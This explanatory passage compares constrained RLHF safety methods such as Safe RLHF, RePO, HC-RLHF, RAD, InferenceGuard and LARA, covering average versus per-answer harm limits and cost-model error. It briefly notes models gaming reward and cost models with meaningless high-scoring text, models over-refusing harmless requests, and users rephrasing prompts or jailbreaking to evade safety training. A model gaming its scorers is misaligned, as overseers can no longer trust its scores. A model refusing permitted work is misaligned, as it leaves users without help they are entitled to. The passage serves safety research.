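A test can also miss a separate kind of risk. If one query in 50,000 triggers a fault unrelated to the others, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query. The ten highest scores would then give no information about the fault, just as a record of snowmelt floods gives none about floods caused by hurricanes. Even without such a fault, a line fitted to ten points can vary considerably between tests.

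How far a forecast extends beyond the data also matters. Bulletin 17C normally estimates floods no rarer than about 1 in 500 years, which is about seven times the length of a 68-year record, and it requires much longer historical or palaeoflood records to go further. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the evaluation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extension. They expect the method to work at that scale but could not check, because they would have had to generate that many queries. They also propose updating the forecasts during deployment, when real queries would show whether the riskiest cases were becoming more dangerous than the line predicted.

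## Average and per-answer harm limits in language-model training

Developers can forecast a language model's rare harmful answers after training it. They can also try to make such answers rarer during training, and the best-known method limits the average harm.

The usual way to turn a language model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In Markov decision process terms, the prompt is the initial state, each new word is an action, and the finished answer ends the episode. Because the score usually comes only at the end, many papers treat the whole answer as one action.

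### Safe RLHF

A single preference score mixes helpfulness with harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated them. Their annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. From the harm data they trained a cost model $C(x,y)$, which scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that people find $y$ more harmful than $y'$ is modelled as

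$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x,y)-C(x,y'))}}$$

An answer that scores 2 points above another therefore has an 88% probability of being the more harmful of the two. The safety labels set the zero point, so harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below. The scale has no unit, unlike a flood depth or a repair bill.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score at most zero. This was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

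$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

$R$ is the reward model's score, and $d$ sets how far below zero the average cost must be. They used 0 in the first of three training rounds and 3 in the other two. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ puts a price on cost, as at the imaginary dam, but the update changes its logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k + d)$$

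$\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs. With $\alpha = 0.04$, an average 5 points over the limit raises the multiplier $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.22. Updating the logarithm of $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive.

Human labellers found that the starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, this fell to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjustable multiplier. The multiplier was not the only reason the answers became safer, because before the later rounds researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data.

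### How safe answers offset harmful ones

When costs cannot be negative, limiting the average cost to zero rules out all harm. But costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so a very safe answer can offset a harmful one in the average.

| Prompt | Cost, model A | Cost, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a bread recipe | −12 | −3 |
| Summarise a news story | −10 | −3 |
| Explain a medicine's side effects | −8 | −2 |
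| Enter a neighbour's house unnoticed | +6 | −1 |
| Forge a prescription | +9 | −1 |
| **Average cost** | −3 | −2 |
| **Average of max(cost, 0)** | 3 | 0 |
| **Average of the worst fifth** | 9 | −1 |

Model A helps with a burglary and a forgery but meets an average harm limit of −3, which Model B fails even though it gives no harmful answers. Harmless answers with very low scores, such as a bread recipe at −12, bring down A's average, but nobody is safer because the recipe scores −12 instead of −3.

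Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). It can leave a model too restrictive on some prompts and harmful on others. They showed this with a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were harmful. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, but training with a penalty on each harmful answer steadily reduced their number.

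### A penalty on each harmful answer

The penalty that Peng and colleagues used, rectified policy optimization (RePO), counts only costs above zero:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\big]$$

Integrated chance constraints limit the expected excess over a threshold, and RePO tries to reduce it to zero. A safe answer affects training only through its helpfulness, so making it even safer brings no extra reward. The weight $\lambda$ rises whenever a batch contains a harmful answer and never falls, but Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable. With the cap, a high enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer. A language model also normally gives every possible next word some probability, so training can make harmful answers very rare without ruling them out.

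Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
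| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama had an average cost almost 7 points below zero, even though 23% of its answers were harmful according to the same cost model.

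RePO had the highest safety rate in every comparison. The cost model's percentages are biased somewhat in RePO's favour, because the same model supplied the penalty during RePO's training. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model used as an independent judge, also ranked RePO safest but rated many more answers unsafe. Most of GPT-4's test prompts came from other datasets, so the gap between the cost model's 96% and GPT-4's 72% reflects harder or different prompts as well as any errors by the cost model.

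### A test before release

A training program estimates the average cost from samples, and the true average may be higher. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts to test the finished model. Their method, HC-RLHF, releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost meets the limit $\tau$:

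$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau$$

Here $m$ is the number of test prompts, $s$ the standard deviation of the costs, and $t$ a quantile of Student's t-distribution. Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10, the limit is zero and $\delta$ is 10%. With 100 prompts the bound is about +0.8, so the method reports that it found no solution. With 4,000 prompts the bound is −0.3, and the model passes. To make a pass more likely, training applies a stricter limit, to the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

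If the average of the test costs is normally distributed, the probability that the method releases a model that breaks the limit is at most $\delta$. In 30 trials with $\delta$ set to 10%, it released no such model. If the trials were independent, this result would give a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the permitted 10%, but they resampled their training data and so were not fully independent. Every model also passed the test, so the experiment did not show the test stopping an unsafe one.

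A second experiment used stricter limits, with one run at each. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. HC-RLHF's confidence applies only to the average, so a model that behaved like model A would also pass, given enough test prompts.

HC-RLHF tests only the final model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used during training to meet its average limits, because people have to read and judge those policies' answers. In its experiments, the usual multiplier method repeatedly crossed the limit during training, while the proposed method never did.

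### Limits on the whole range of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model's whole distribution of costs with that of the model before reinforcement learning. Let $Q_\pi(p)$ be the cost that a share $p$ of the trained model's answers stay below, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(p)$ the same for the earlier model. Ideally $Q_\pi(p)$ is no higher at any $p$, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance. Their method, RAD, replaces this with a condition that is easier to optimise:

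$$\int_0^1 w(p)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(p) - Q_\pi(p),\,0\big)\,dp \ \ge\ \kappa$$

The weights $w$ set how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights count all parts the same, and putting all the weight on the worst share targets the tail average.

The condition adds up improvements and ignores deterioration, so improvements in safe answers can again offset worse harmful ones. Suppose half the earlier model's answers have a harm score of −5 and half have +5. If training moves the safe half to −25 and the harmful half to +10, the integral with equal weights is 10, so the model meets a requirement of 10 although its harmful answers have become worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not by itself establish dominance. Their guarantee of lower risk requires the deterioration to vanish, which they say typically happens as training converges. If only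 the worst tenth of answers were weighted, the model in this example would be rejected, because those answers have not improved.

In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, they set $\kappa$ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a comparable average limit of −10.

| Method | Share of answers safe, by cost model |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
| RAD, weight near one quantile | 88% |
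| RAD, tail average | 97% |
| RAD, four other weightings | 94–96% |

RAD's gain came from giving extra weight to the tail of most harmful answers. With equal weights it did no better than Safe RLHF, and results from the single-quantile version varied widely between runs. The tail-average version had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF but a lower one in the tail, so ranking the models by average harm would have favoured Safe RLHF despite its more harmful worst answers.

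The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers and not used in training. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged the tail-average version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9%, and tied on the rest. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Two versions with gradually increasing weights did somewhat better. One was judged less harmful on about 28% of prompts and more harmful on about 20%, and the other less harmful on about 30% and more harmful on about 21%.

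### A budget for each answer

InferenceGuard applies a limit while the model writes and leaves its parameters unchanged. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, use the almost-sure limit and safety budget of Sootla and colleagues. Each answer has its own budget, and the cost of each new word counts against it. These costs cannot be negative, so later safe words cannot pay for earlier harmful ones, and one user's safe answer cannot pay for another's harmful one. The program works as follows:

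1. Generate several possible continuations of the answer, each a block of words.
2. Use a small neural network to predict whether each continuation will lead to a finished answer within the budget, and how helpful that answer will be.
3. Give a very large penalty to continuations that are likely to exceed the budget, keep the best ones and repeat.

Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy for an infinite penalty satisfies the limit with probability one, provided that some policy has a finite cost. In practice, their program uses a finite penalty, relies on a prediction that may be wrong, and chooses from a limited number of continuations. With a budget of 10, it kept 91.04% of answers within the limit on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, the final model from Safe RLHF. Even with no violations in all 3,400 test samples, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be about 0.09%,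 or almost 900 violations a day for a system that gives a million answers a day.

The safety rate measured on Alpaca-7B was far below the theorem's "almost surely" guarantee. On both models, the method still had the highest safety rate of those tested.

### A comparison from 2026

The most recent broad comparison is by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Their method, LARA, also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In its simplest use, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest value of

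$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)$$

A small set of prompts is enough to choose the weight $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the average harm, so repeatedly halving the search range quickly finds the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the average limit.

They compared this with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and several methods that steer the model word by word, using 1,024 test prompts. SafeDPO does not use a cost model. It finds pairs in which people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, swaps the preference, and trains on the result (*BSO*, 2026).

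Safe RLHF, the oldest of these safety methods, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in scores from both the reward and cost models and GPT-4o-mini. LARA was the best of the methods without retraining and came close to SafeDPO. Because the comparison did not include RePO, HC-RLHF, RAD or InferenceGuard, it supports training with a limit over choosing among finished answers, but provides little evidence on whether an average limit is better than a per-answer one. The models were also small, at about 3 billion parameters.

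The measured effect of the weight depended on the judge. The reward and cost models rated answers chosen with no penalty as very harmful and those chosen with a penalty of 0.6 as much safer, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed little. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. Alternatively, some of the improvement may exist only in the cost scores. Human ratings of the same answers would help settle the question.

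### Errors in the cost model and changes in users

All of these limits apply to a score. If $H$ is the true harm of an answer, measured on the same scale, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \mathbb{E}[C] + \mathbb{E}[H - C]$$

More test prompts make the estimate of the first term more precise but don't change the second. In the example with 4,000 prompts, the margin for sampling error was 0.2. If the cost model underestimates harm by 1 point on average, the released model breaks the limit however many prompts the developer adds. Per-answer limits have the same weakness, because a harmful answer that the cost model scores at −2 incurs no penalty.

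Dai and colleagues measured some of this error. Their first cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test answers as safe or unsafe, but the next two were correct only about 85% of the time, on data that included answers to more difficult prompts. The cost models' rankings of which of two answers was more harmful matched human judgments about three-quarters of the time. The annotators agreed with each other on safety in only 66.53% of cases, so some of the disagreement has no correct answer for a better model to learn.

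Accuracy on ordinary test answers may also overstate how accurately the reward and cost models score answers after training. Training favours answers with high rewards and low costs, and the models will have scored some of these wrongly. Peng and colleagues had to choose the scale of their reward and cost terms carefully to stop the language model from producing meaningless text that scored well. Most methods also penalise large departures from the original model, partly for this reason.

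A change in what users ask can push the average over its limit even if the cost model is perfect. Suppose harmful requests make up 20% of prompts, and the cost model scores their answers 12 on average and all other answers −5. The overall average is −1.6, which meets a limit of zero. If the share of harmful requests doubles, the average rises to +1.8, although the model answers every prompt as before. Chittepu and colleagues state that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and use, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. For LARA, they suggest choosing $\lambda$ on many resampled sets of prompts and using one of the higher values, but they have not analysed how well this works. Resampling cannot add kinds of request missing from the original set.

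Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to future work. Safe RLHF covers only single answers, so its limit does not account for harm that builds up over a conversation in which each answer looks acceptable.

### Helpfulness and excessive refusal

A stricter limit can make a model less useful. In the LARA comparison, raising $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and improved safety only marginally. In helpfulness comparisons against Safe RLHF, four versions of RAD were about equal to it. The other three, including the tail-average version, won less often. In InferenceGuard's tests, one word-by-word method stayed safe mostly by giving very short answers, which received poor rewards.

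Other experiments found no such loss. RePO raised the helpfulness score while Safe RLHF lowered it. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF for helpfulness in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF in 30%. These results do not mean that strict limits make models more helpful. The best reward under the per-answer limit cannot exceed the best under the average limit, because any policy that keeps every cost at or below zero also keeps the average there. Safe RLHF's average cost in the RePO tests was far below zero, which suggests that training had not found the most helpful policy its limit allowed.

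Dai and colleagues point out that refusing to answer can count as safe without helping the user. Under an average limit, refusing a harmless question may also allow a harmful answer elsewhere, if the refusal gets a very low harm score that brings the average down.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, therefore gives refusal a limit of its own. Let $p_h$ be the probability, according to a scoring model, that an answer gives real help with a harmful request, and $p_r$ the probability that it refuses or deflects. For harmful prompts $\mathcal H$ and benign prompts $\mathcal B$, the limits are

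$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal H}[p_h] \le \varepsilon_h, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal B}[p_r] \le \varepsilon_r$$

Each limit has its own multiplier. The scoring model scores only the answer, because such models tend to rate innocent requests as harmful, and a reward based on those ratings would push the language model towards refusing everything.

This arrangement removes much of the offsetting. Probabilities cannot be negative, so no answer, however safe, can count as less than zero in the harm average, and benign prompts are excluded from that average. If $\varepsilon_h$ is 1%, at most 2% of answers to harmful prompts can have a $p_h$ of 50% or more. The limits still apply to the scoring model's estimated rates on training prompts.

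It may be impossible to meet both limits. Suppose 10% of the benign prompts are worded identically to 10% of the harmful ones, such as a question about a dangerous dose that could come from a worried parent or a poisoner. If the model refuses these prompts with probability $p$ and otherwise gives real help, it refuses at least $0.1p$ of benign requests and helps with at least $0.1(1-p)$ of harmful ones. The two rates add up to at least 10%, so training cannot bring both down to 4%. The developer has to accept more of one kind of error or find out more about who is asking.
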